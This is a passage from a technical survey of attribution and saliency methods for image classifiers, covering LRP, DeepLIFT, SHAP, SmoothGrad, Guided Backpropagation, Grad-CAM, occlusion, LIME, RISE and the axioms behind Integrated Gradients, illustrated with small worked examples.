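Bach and colleagues' layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the class score as a quantity of *relevance* and passes it back through the network one layer at a time, without explicitly using derivatives. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electrical circuit, in which as much current leaves a junction as enters it.

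Bach and colleagues define LRP by this conservation requirement, which many rules for dividing the relevance satisfy. Let $z_{ij}$ be what unit $i$ contributes to the input of unit $j$, its activation times the connecting weight, and let $z_j$ be the total input of unit $j$, including its bias. The *epsilon rule* divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

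The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by nearly zero. If contributions of 5 and −4.9 add up to 0.1, then without $\varepsilon$ one unit of relevance would split into shares of 50 and −49. However, $\varepsilon$ absorbs some relevance, as biases do, and a very large $\varepsilon$ absorbs nearly all of it.

The *alpha-beta rule* handles positive and negative contributions separately. In the notation of *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), leaving out the stabilizing constant, it is

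$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

where $z_{ij}^+$ and $z_{ij}^-$ are the sizes of the positive and negative contributions, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their totals. (Bach and colleagues wrote $\beta$ with the opposite sign, so in their version $\alpha + \beta = 1$.) Suppose a unit with a relevance of 3 receives contributions of 4 and −1. The epsilon rule, with a negligible $\varepsilon$, returns 4 and −1. The alpha-beta rule returns 6 and −3 if $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, but 3 and 0 if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Each pair adds up to 3. The user therefore chooses how prominent the evidence against a class will be, and the last setting removes it altogether.

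In the two-pixel network, the output is a bias of 1 minus the hidden unit's activation, which is 0. The entire score comes from the bias, so the bias receives all the relevance and both rules give the pixels $(0, 0)$. Bach and colleagues say that a user can redistribute the bias's share among the units below, but the user must also choose how to divide it.

People often combine rules within one network. For example, *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* used the epsilon rule with $\varepsilon = 1$ in the fully connected layer and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. Two papers that both report "LRP" may therefore have computed quite different maps.

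### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backward through the layers, but it explains differences from a reference. The software runs the network twice, once on the reference input and once on the image, and records every unit's value both times. At a non-linear unit, the *Rescale rule* replaces the derivative with the ratio of the two changes:

$$m = \frac{\phi(z) - \phi(z')}{z - z'}$$

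Here $z$ is the unit's input for the image and $z'$ its input for the reference. When the two are almost equal, the software uses the ordinary derivative to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. The backward pass multiplies the units' ratios or derivatives by the unchanged connection weights along each path, then adds up the paths, as backpropagation does with derivatives. The last step multiplies the result for each pixel by $x_i - x'_i$.

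In the two-pixel network, moving from a black reference to the image lowers the hidden unit's input from 1 to −0.5 and its output from 1 to 0. The ratio of the output change to the input change is $(-1)/(-1.5) = 2/3$, although the derivative at the image is 0. The weights from each pixel to the hidden unit and from the hidden unit to the output are all −1, so each pixel's multiplier is $(-1) \times 2/3 \times (-1) = 2/3$. Multiplying by the pixel values, 1 and 0.5, gives $(0.667, 0.333)$, the same as Integrated Gradients.

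DeepLIFT also removes the jump in attribution at $x = 10$ for $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$. With a reference of zero, it assigns $x$ a contribution equal to the output, which is small just above 10, and assigns nothing to the bias. The method needs a single backward pass after forward passes on the input and the reference.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. For an image, the players are the pixels. Start with the reference input, switch the pixels to their real values one at a time, and credit each pixel with the change in score when its turn comes. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order. In a formula,

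$$R_i = \sum_{A \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|A|!\,(d - |A| - 1)!}{d!}\, \big[ v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A) \big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $d$ pixels, and $v(A)$ is the score when only the pixels in $A$ have their real values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pixels in $A$ come before pixel $i$.

In the two-pixel network, the pixels can be added in only two orders. If the first pixel is added first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. If the second is added first, it raises the score to 0.5, and the first adds the other 0.5. The first pixel's average contribution is therefore $(1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75$, and the second's is $(0 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25$.

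An MNIST image has 784 pixels and therefore $2^{784}$ subsets, more than $10^{235}$. Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017 as a framework for calculating or approximating Shapley values. Its general-purpose version, KernelSHAP, runs the network on a sample of subsets and fits a linear model to the scores, with one coefficient per pixel. It weights the subsets so that, if it used them all, the coefficients would equal the Shapley values. In the two-pixel case, the coefficients must sum to 1 and be as close as possible to 1 and 0.5, the scores for each pixel alone. The best fit is again 0.75 and 0.25.

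Other approximations are based on the methods above. Shrikumar and colleagues describe DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of Shapley values, and *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) uses it in that way. Gradient SHAP averages gradients taken at random points between the image and randomly chosen reference inputs. These versions need much less computation, but they compute something closer to DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients than to an average over all orders.

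Switching pixels one at a time takes a lot of computation, and Sundararajan, Taly and Yan point out that it also produces hybrids of the image and the reference. A digit with random pixels missing may look like nothing in the training data, so the network's score for it may mean little.

Sarpong and Commey distinguish three ways to define $v(A)$. The first fills in the absent pixels from one fixed reference. The second fills them in from images drawn at random, regardless of what the present pixels show. The third averages the score over images that agree with the present pixels. The last two give the same values if the pixels are independent, but neighbouring pixels in a digit are not independent.

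Suppose the score is $x_1$, and in the data $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, with both pixels white (1) in half of the images and black (0) in the rest. For a white image, filling in absent pixels at random gives attributions of $(0.5, 0)$, because the network ignores the second pixel. Averaging over images that agree with the present pixels gives $(0.25, 0.25)$, because the second pixel's value determines the first's. The second result reflects the data as well as the network, so it would mislead someone who wants to know only what the network uses.

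### Why the totals agree but the shares differ

The results for the two-pixel network at $(1, 0.5)$ with a black reference are:

| Method | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values both track the score as the input changes from black to the image, and credit each rise to the pixels being changed. The credits sum to 1 on any route, but the split can differ. Integrated Gradients brightens both pixels together, the first twice as fast as the second, so the first has contributed twice as much when the score stops rising. Shapley values average the credits over two routes, each of which changes one pixel at a time. On one of these routes, the first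 pixel saturates the network alone, so the second gets no credit.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can divide the same score very differently. Take the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$ with the reference $(0, 0)$. Along the straight line from the reference to the input, $x_1$ is always the smaller value, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the whole score, giving $(1, 0)$. Raising either input alone leaves the minimum at 0, so the Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5)$.

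The inventors of these methods disagree about which result is better. Shrikumar and colleagues consider it misleading to give all the credit to one input, because both are needed. Their second DeepLIFT rule, RevealCancel, averages the effects of the positive and negative inputs to each unit over the two orders in which they can be added, and gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ here. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan consider a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. They seem to be right, since only small changes to the first input affect the score, but the score would be zero without the second.

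RevealCancel does not always reproduce the Shapley values. In the two-pixel network, both pixels push the hidden unit in the same direction, so the rule groups them together and still returns $(0.667, 0.333)$.

### When the methods coincide

Ancona and colleagues found that several of these methods differ only in what they substitute for the derivative at each non-linear unit. Gradient times input uses the derivative $\phi'(z)$ itself. The epsilon rule amounts to using $\phi(z)/z$, provided that the denominator includes the bias and $\varepsilon$ is negligible. DeepLIFT uses the ratio of differences from the reference. From this they proved three equivalences:

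- If all the non-linear units are ReLUs, the epsilon rule gives the same result as gradient times input. The network may have biases.
- If the network has no biases and its activation function is zero at zero, as the ReLU and tanh are, the epsilon rule gives the same result as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with an all-zero reference.
- If the model is linear, both of these methods agree with gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, given a zero reference. So does occlusion, which sets one pixel at a time to zero and measures the change in score.

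The first result holds because, for a ReLU, $\phi(z)/z$ equals the derivative, which is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when it is negative.

With ReLU units, no biases and a zero reference, gradient times input, the epsilon rule, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients all give the same attributions. Integrated Gradients matches the others because scaling an image up from black switches no unit on or off, so the gradient is constant along the path. Shapley values can still differ, as they do for the minimum function, which a network can compute without biases as $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. The two-pixel network has biases, which is why its results in the table fall into different groups.

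When the conditions fail, the methods can give very different results. A sigmoid unit outputs 0.5 for an input of zero, so $\phi(z)/z$ becomes enormous near zero. On MNIST networks with sigmoid units, Ancona and colleagues found that the epsilon rule concentrated the attribution on a few pixels and produced no meaningful map. *Playing the Network Backward* notes that the equivalences also do not cover the alpha-beta rule. A test result for gradient times input therefore also applies to the epsilon rule on ReLU networks, but not to the mixed rules many LRP users prefer.

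DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agree exactly in the two-pixel network, but only approximately in deeper ones. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* demonstrates the gap with two small networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The networks $f$ and $g$ compute the same function. At $(3, 1)$ with a zero reference, Integrated Gradients gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both, while DeepLIFT gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for $f$ but $(2, -1)$ for $g$. DeepLIFT's results differ because it takes its ratios at the internal units, which the two networks arrange differently.

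Ancona and colleagues found a very high correlation between the attributions of DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, except in networks that multiply one unit's output by another's, where DeepLIFT's attributions no longer add up to the right total. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, compared attribution methods on ImageNet photographs by measuring how well their maps pick out the object. DeepLIFT scored 0.551, Gradient SHAP 0.552 and Integrated Gradients 0.554, against 0.425 for random maps. These averages give little reason to prefer one of the three methods, though their individual maps may still differ.

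### How the reference input decides the result

All of these methods compare the image with a reference, even when the user has not chosen one. Gradient times input and LRP have an implicit reference of zero. In Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, the reference appears explicitly in the factor $x_i - x'_i$, so a pixel equal to its reference value always gets a score of zero. The same is true of Shapley values with a fixed reference, because replacing such a pixel with its reference value does not change the image.

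With a black reference, a black pixel gets zero however much the network relies on it. This is a serious restriction on MNIST, because a 3 differs from an 8 largely in the gaps on its left, where an 8 would have ink. The plain gradient can mark these gaps, but no map with a black reference can.

An all-zero reference is not always a black image. Shrikumar and colleagues used one for MNIST because zero was the background value. Ancona and colleagues scaled the same images so that the background was −1 and the strokes were 1, which made their all-zero reference a uniform mid-grey. With this reference, Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty middle of a 0. The empty middle is a sensible clue for that digit, but with a black reference its pixels would have scored zero.

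Pixel scaling alone can change the attributions, as the linear model $S = 2x_1 + 5x_2$ shows. If pixels run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a picture with a white first pixel and a black second one scores 2, and gradient times input gives attributions of 2 and 0. Rewriting the same model for pixels that run from −1 to 1 gives $S = u_1 + 2.5u_2 + 3.5$. The same picture is now $(1, -1)$ and still scores 2, but its attributions are 1 and −2.5. The second is negative because zero now means mid-grey instead of black, and a black pixel lowers the score relative to a mid-grey one. Anyone comparing maps from two MNIST papers therefore needs to know how each scaled the images.

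Sundararajan, Taly and Yan suggest that a reference should have a score close to zero, so that the attributions explain nearly the whole prediction, and should contain no signal. A score close to zero is not enough on its own, because a tiny adversarial change to a picture of a microscope can produce an image that scores zero for "elephant", and traces of the microscope would then appear in the map. They prefer a black image to one of random noise, which would also meet both criteria, because black may show edges more cleanly. This is a judgement about the map's appearance and does not show that the map is more faithful.

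### Blurred, average and sampled references

A *blurred* copy of the picture can serve as the reference. It keeps the broad areas of light and dark but removes detail, so the attributions show what the detail adds to the class score. On photographs, using a blurred reference avoids overlooking dark objects just because they are dark, as happens with a black reference. But a pixel in the middle of an evenly coloured area hardly changes when the picture is blurred, so it gets almost no attribution.

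An *average* reference sets each pixel to its mean value over the data. On MNIST, a black pixel near the centre can then get credit for being darker than usual, while a corner pixel, which is black in every image, still gets none. But the average of many digits is a grey blur, and the network may respond to it unpredictably.

With *sampled* references, the software computes a separate map against each of many real images and averages the maps. Shrikumar and colleagues did something similar for DNA, using shuffled versions of each sequence as references. Averaging the maps isn't the same as averaging the references first, as Integrated Gradients on the two-pixel network shows:

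| Reference | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, (0, 0) | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 |
| First pixel grey, second black, (0.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| White, (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of black and white, (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Black and white separately, maps averaged | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.5 |

A white reference already has a score of 1, so there is no difference to explain. The average image is also bright enough to saturate the network, so it produces a blank map. Averaging the two maps preserves half the information from the black reference. Making only the first pixel grey changes the division from two-to-one to equal.

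Other proposals change the path, and some also change the starting point. Sarpong and Commey describe paths that adapt to the network, pass through less and less blurred copies of the image, or are defined by a generative model. A path defined by a generative model can avoid the unnatural images that lie on a straight line from a black image to a photograph. All these methods keep the total correct, but they divide it differently among the pixels and add their own settings.

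None of these proposals has become the standard. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that papers should state the reference along with the map. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For an MNIST digit, black works well for finding which strokes support the prediction but poorly for finding which gaps do.

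## Methods that smooth, filter or coarsen the gradient, or do without it

Several of the best-known saliency methods do not divide the class score into additive shares. SmoothGrad averages the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation filters it, and Grad-CAM computes it on a coarser grid. Occlusion, LIME and RISE hide parts of the image and run the network again, without using derivatives.

### SmoothGrad

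*SmoothGrad* traced the derivative of a class score with respect to one pixel while changing a photograph by an amount too small to see. The derivative swung sharply, although the network classified every version correctly. If that is typical, the gradient at any single image means little, and an average over the neighbourhood may mean more. The method therefore adds random noise to the image $n$ times, computes the gradient for each noisy copy and averages the results:

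$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x + \epsilon_k), \qquad \epsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

The user chooses the noise level $\sigma$ and the number of copies. The inventors, judging by eye, preferred a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the range between the darkest and brightest pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

In the two-pixel network from the earlier sections, the plain gradient at $(1, 0.5)$ is zero. When SmoothGrad adds noise with $\sigma = 0.5$, about 24% of the noisy copies have a pixel sum below 1, where both derivatives are 1, so each pixel scores about 0.24. But this $\sigma$ is half the pixel range. The score falls to about 0.04 when $\sigma$ is 20% of the range, and to about 0.0002 at 10%. With the recommended settings, SmoothGrad therefore relieves saturation only for images near the edge of a flat region. It also gives both pixels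 the same score, although one is twice as bright, because it still measures sensitivity rather than contribution.

The signed average has an exact meaning, because averaging and differentiating can change places:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla S_c(x + \epsilon)\big] = \nabla\, \mathbb{E}\big[S_c(x + \epsilon)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the gradient of a smoothed model, whose score for an image is the network's average score over noisy copies of that image. So the map is a correct gradient, but of the smoothed model rather than the network the user wanted to explain.

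Taking absolute values before averaging removes this property. Suppose the derivative is +1 for half the noisy copies and −1 for the other half. The signed average is 0, which matches the flat smoothed score, but the average of the absolute values is 1. This average measures how steep the score is near the input, regardless of sign. *SmoothGrad* favours signed values on MNIST, where the digits are always white, and absolute values on ImageNet, where a ball may be darker or lighter than its background.

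Two variants also discard the sign. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients across the noisy copies, which is about 0.18 for each pixel in the example. Squared SmoothGrad averages the squared gradients, which gives 0.24.

Noise can also push pixels outside the range of real images. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the speckle that survives smoothing to these out-of-range values, and estimates this extra noise at up to 12.62%. The problem should be worse on MNIST, where black is the lowest possible value, so about half the noise draws for a black pixel fall below it. Nearly 80% of MNIST pixels are black, so about 40% of the pixels in each noisy copy are out of range unless the software clips the values.

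NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights instead of the input, and FusionGrad, as *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) describes it, combines NoiseGrad with SmoothGrad. *SmoothGrad* also reports that adding noise to the training images made the maps cleaner on MNIST and ImageNet. Training on noisy images produces a different network, so the cleaner maps do not explain the original one any better.

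### DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which patterns in an image excite a unit deep inside a network. Their DeconvNet keeps the activity of one unit, sets the rest of its layer to zero and works back to the pixels. At each layer it performs three operations:

1. *Unpool.* Many networks contain max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window. DeconvNet records where that value was and puts the signal back there.
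2. *Rectify.* It sets negative signals to zero.
3. *Filter.* It applies the layer's filters in reverse.

Apart from the second operation, this is essentially ordinary backpropagation. Guided Backpropagation, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, proposed for networks without max-pooling, combines DeconvNet's rule with that of the plain gradient. Let $z$ be a ReLU unit's input on the forward pass and $R$ the signal that reaches the unit from above on the backward pass. Writing $[\,\cdot\,]$ for 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, the unit passes down

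$$R' = \begin{cases} R \cdot [z > 0] & \text{plain gradient} \\ R \cdot [R > 0] & \text{DeconvNet} \\ R \cdot [z > 0] \cdot [R > 0] & \text{Guided Backpropagation} \end{cases}$$

| Input $z$ | Signal $R$ | Plain gradient | DeconvNet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the plain gradient is a derivative. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out under Guided Backpropagation only if some path from it to the output has only active units and positive derivatives. Guided Backpropagation therefore gives many more pixels a value of zero than the gradient does.

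Both methods also discard some real evidence. In the two-pixel network, bright pixels raise the score by switching off a hidden unit that lowers it. The signal reaching that unit is −1, so both methods block it and return a blank map for every input. At $(0, 0)$, where nothing is saturated, the plain gradient is correctly 1 for each pixel.

The pictures look sharp because these methods partly recover the input image, which has little to do with the prediction. A filter is active on a patch of the image when it resembles the patch. Guided Backpropagation adds up the active filters with only positive weights, so with enough filters their differences average out and the sum looks like the patch. The plain gradient adds the same filters with weights of both signs, so they largely cancel. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) prove a version of this for random weights in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing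 Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, and estimate that around a thousand filters are enough for a 3-by-3 colour patch. DeconvNet gets a similar effect from max-pooling, because the recorded positions carry information about the image.

If a map is a partial copy of the photograph, it should look much the same whichever class the user asks about. Nie and colleagues tested this with a picture of a tabby cat and VGG-16, a standard ImageNet network. The plain gradient changed greatly from one class score to another, while the Guided Backpropagation and DeconvNet maps hardly changed. In later experiments, Guided Backpropagation maps changed little when a network's weights were randomised, which fits the same explanation.

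### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM gives up fine detail in order to distinguish between classes. A convolutional layer produces a stack of small images, or *channels*, each showing where in the picture one filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, use the last such layer, because it still records positions but its filters respond to complex things such as parts of objects. The method has four steps:

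1. Run the image forward and store the channels $A^k$ of that layer. In VGG-16 each is a grid of 14 by 14 values.
2. Compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every value in the grid, and average the derivatives over each channel. This gives one weight per channel, $\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \partial S_c / \partial A^k_{ij}$, where $Z$ is the number of positions.
3. Add up the channels with these weights and set negative totals to zero: $L = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\big)$.
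4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the new pixels smoothly.

Suppose two channels have weights 0.5 and −1. Where their values are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is 1. Where their values are 1 and 2, the sum is −1.5, and the ReLU sets it to 0, which removes evidence against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that without the ReLU, the maps sometimes spread to other objects. To show the opposing evidence instead, they reverse the sign of the derivatives in the second step.

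The coarseness matters more for small images. With VGG-16, each grid value covers a 16-by-16-pixel square of a 224-by-224 photograph. A small MNIST network that halves the image's width and height twice leaves a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell is about as wide as a pen stroke, so the map can point to the top of a 7 but cannot trace it.

*Guided Grad-CAM* multiplies the enlarged Grad-CAM map, pixel by pixel, by a Guided Backpropagation map of the same image. In an example from Selvaraju and colleagues, the product highlights a cat's stripes, which they take to be important for the prediction "tiger cat". This interpretation is doubtful because Grad-CAM selects the region, but the detail inside it comes from Guided Backpropagation, which would probably have highlighted the stripes for any class.

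### Occlusion

Covering a region of an image is the most direct way to test whether it matters. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In one picture of a dog and a tennis ball, covering the dog's face lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and changed the network's prediction to "tennis ball".

In the two-pixel network, blackening the first pixel lowers the score from 1 to 0.5, and blackening the second changes nothing, so occlusion gives $(0.5, 0)$. These attributions account for only half the score because each pixel partly makes up for the loss of the other.

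Occlusion also needs a covering colour, which works like a reference input. On MNIST, covering a gap in a digit with a black square doesn't change the image, so the gap gets no attribution, just as with a black reference. A grey square does change the image, but the network may respond to it as if it were extra ink.

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the faithfulness of their methods, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, by comparing the maps they produced with occlusion maps. Over 2,510 photographs, the average rank correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM. Both scored higher than Guided Backpropagation, at 0.168, but all three correlations are low.

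### LIME

LIME hides many regions at once and fits a simple model to the results. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier, whether of text, tables or images. For an image, the software first divides the picture into *superpixels*, which are connected patches of similar colour. It then greys out random sets of them, runs the network on each altered image and looks for the weights $w$ that minimize

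$$\sum_{z} e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2$$

Here $z$ is an altered image, $z'$ is a list of ones and zeros recording which superpixels are visible, $f(z)$ is the network's output and $D$ is the distance from the original. The exponential makes images close to the original count more. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a limited number of superpixels (ten in one example by Ribeiro and colleagues) and fits weights only to those.

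The width $\sigma$ can change the attributions. If each pixel of the two-pixel network is a superpixel and black is the covering colour, there are four possible images. When all four have equal weight, a linear fit with a constant term gives $(0.75, 0.25)$, the same as the Shapley values. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the result moves towards $(0.5, 0)$, the occlusion result.

LIME's explanations also depend on how the image is divided into superpixels. Even the number of patches depends on both the image and the segmentation program (*When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, 2026), and LIME cannot distinguish between pixels in the same patch. It also cannot explain a prediction that rests on the whole picture, such as Ribeiro and colleagues' example of a model that calls sepia photographs "retro". Grey patches also make images unlike any in the network's training data, so *Explaining image classifiers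 by removing input features using generative models* (2019) fills the removed regions with synthesized content instead.

### RISE

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, replaced superpixels with random masks. The software fills a 7-by-7 grid with ones and zeros at equal odds, enlarges it smoothly to more than the size of the image and crops it at a random offset. Multiplying the picture by this mask darkens some regions and leaves others visible. After running the network on $N$ masked copies, the software averages the masks $M_j$, weighting each by the probability $p_c$ that the network gave the class:

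$$R_i \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{j=1}^{N} p_c(x \odot M_j)\, M_{j,i}$$

*Explaining by Removing* (2020) notes that, apart from the smoothing of the masks, a pixel's RISE score is the mean prediction over the masks that keep it. With all four masks equally likely and the network's score in place of a probability, the pixels in the two-pixel network get RISE scores of $(1, 0.75)$. A third pixel that the network ignored would get 0.625, the mean over all masks. A high RISE score is therefore evidence of importance only if it exceeds that mean.

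Sarpong and Commey group occlusion, LIME and RISE together because each depends on which altered images are tried. None needs the network's weights, so all three work when the user can see only the model's outputs.

### Cost in model calls

Hiding regions takes far more computation than a single gradient. Typical settings for a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels are:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
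|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | part of 1 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 copies | 50 | 50 |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square moved 8 pixels at a time | 441 | 0 |
| LIME | 1,000 | 0 |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 | 0 |

A backward pass takes roughly as long as one or two forward passes, so RISE can need a few thousand times as much computation as the plain gradient. In 2016 LIME took about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues sometimes got noisy maps from RISE even with 8,000 masks, because these are only a sample of the possible masks. A small MNIST network runs fast enough that a researcher can occlude all 784 pixels one by one.

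### Vision transformers and image-text models

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and uses a mechanism called attention to exchange information between all of them. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients work on it unchanged because they need only derivatives. Occlusion, LIME and RISE also work unchanged because they need only outputs. Grad-CAM works once the patches are arranged back into a grid. DeconvNet and Guided Backpropagation transfer least well, because their rules apply to ReLU units and most vision transformers use a smoother function. Transformers also allow methods based on attention itself, such as attention rollout, which multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to trace which patches feed the output.

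Researchers still use the older methods for comparison. In *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested their own method against the plain gradient, RISE and Grad-ECLIP, a gradient method for CLIP. CLIP scores how well an image matches a text, and attribution methods can explain that score instead of a class score. For models that answer questions about images in words, Gu and colleagues explain the probability of the answer's first token, or word fragment.

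TRACE is based on occlusion. It divides the image into regions, 64 in the classification tests, and searches for the combination that best preserves the prediction. A greedy search, which adds the best remaining region at each step, needs 2,080 forward passes to rank all 64 regions. TRACE instead samples sets with a fixed number of regions, keeps the highest-scoring sets and samples more like them.

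Gu and colleagues also used single TRACE masks to correct answers in which a model reported an object that was not in the picture. This worked in 94.44% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.00% for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, two models that answer questions about images. These corrections show that the masked regions affect the answer, but they do not prove that the original error came from those regions, because a search through many masks may find one that changes the output by making the image strange.

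## Evidence from mathematics: what attributions can and cannot guarantee

A theorem about an attribution method covers every network that meets its conditions, so nobody has to choose test images or judge whether a map looks right. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan turned to theorems in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* because no experimental test they could think of could distinguish a faulty attribution method from a faulty network, or either of these from the side effects of altering images. They listed properties, or axioms, that a good method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them.

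### The axioms, and which of them the plain gradient breaks

Besides completeness, the list contains five axioms:

- *Sensitivity*: if the image and the reference input differ in one pixel and have different scores, that pixel gets a non-zero attribution.
- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however their units are arranged.
- *Linearity*: if one network's score is a weighted sum of two other networks' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
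- *Dummy*: a pixel that never affects the score gets zero.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping two pixels never changes the score, and the two are equal in the image and equal in the reference, they get equal attributions.

The plain gradient satisfies four of the six axioms. It violates completeness, and it violates sensitivity because it is zero wherever the score has saturated. Both of these axioms compare the image with a reference input, which the plain gradient doesn't use. A user who only wants to know how a small change to the image would affect the score doesn't need either one. DeepLIFT and LRP violate implementation invariance instead.

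### What became of the uniqueness claim

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan also claimed that only Integrated Gradients satisfies their axioms, but the two claims behind their argument turned out to be false. Both concern *path methods*, which move from the reference to the image along some route and credit each pixel with the change in score as that pixel changes. The first claim was that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, implementation invariance and the dummy axiom. The second was that only the straight route preserves symmetry.

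The claim about path methods borrowed a theorem from economics about cost sharing. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) points out that in the economic setting extra demand never lowers the total cost and nobody pays a negative share. Class scores have no such restrictions, so the axioms also allow routes that double back. For example, with the score $x_1x_2$, a black reference and two white pixels, a route can brighten the first pixel and then the second, darken them in the same order, and then brighten them again in that order. Attribution along this route satisfies all four axioms but gives the pixels −1 and 2, even though brightening a pixel can never lower this score.

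Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the claim by adding an axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, which forbids negative attributions when the score never falls as pixels move from the reference towards the image. The remaining methods are averages over paths along which no pixel value reverses direction. They include Integrated Gradients, but also Shapley values.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, refuted the claim about symmetry. The axiom applies only to pixels that match each other in both the image and the reference, so the path can bend elsewhere. Their counterexample is a path whose bend shrinks to zero when the pixels match. They admit that it is artificial and see no reason to abandon the straight line. They also found a gap in the proof of completeness, which fails when the path runs along a kink in the function. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the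 straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ runs along such a kink, so Integrated Gradients is undefined.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) then proved that Integrated Gradients is the unique method under each of several other sets of axioms. One set includes *proportionality*, which requires that, with a black reference, a score that depends only on the sum of the pixels be divided among them in proportion to their brightness. For the two-pixel network from the earlier sections, $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, at $(1, 0.5)$, Integrated Gradients satisfies this axiom with attributions of $(0.667, 0.333)$, while the Shapley values of $(0.75, 0.25)$ violate it. Another proof starts from a rule that divides a product of powers among its inputs in proportion to their exponents. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ at $(2,2)$ with a black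 reference, the first input therefore receives 100/101 of the score, whereas Shapley values give each input half.

These proofs are sound, but each relies on an axiom that nearly describes how Integrated Gradients divides a score. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks, and they doubt that a single best method exists. The axioms also don't guarantee stability. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that in networks with ReLUs, Integrated Gradients may change arbitrarily fast as the image changes.

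### The impossibility theorem

People often take a high positive attribution to mean that brightening the pixel would raise the class score, and a zero to mean that the pixel doesn't matter. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked when such conclusions are safe.

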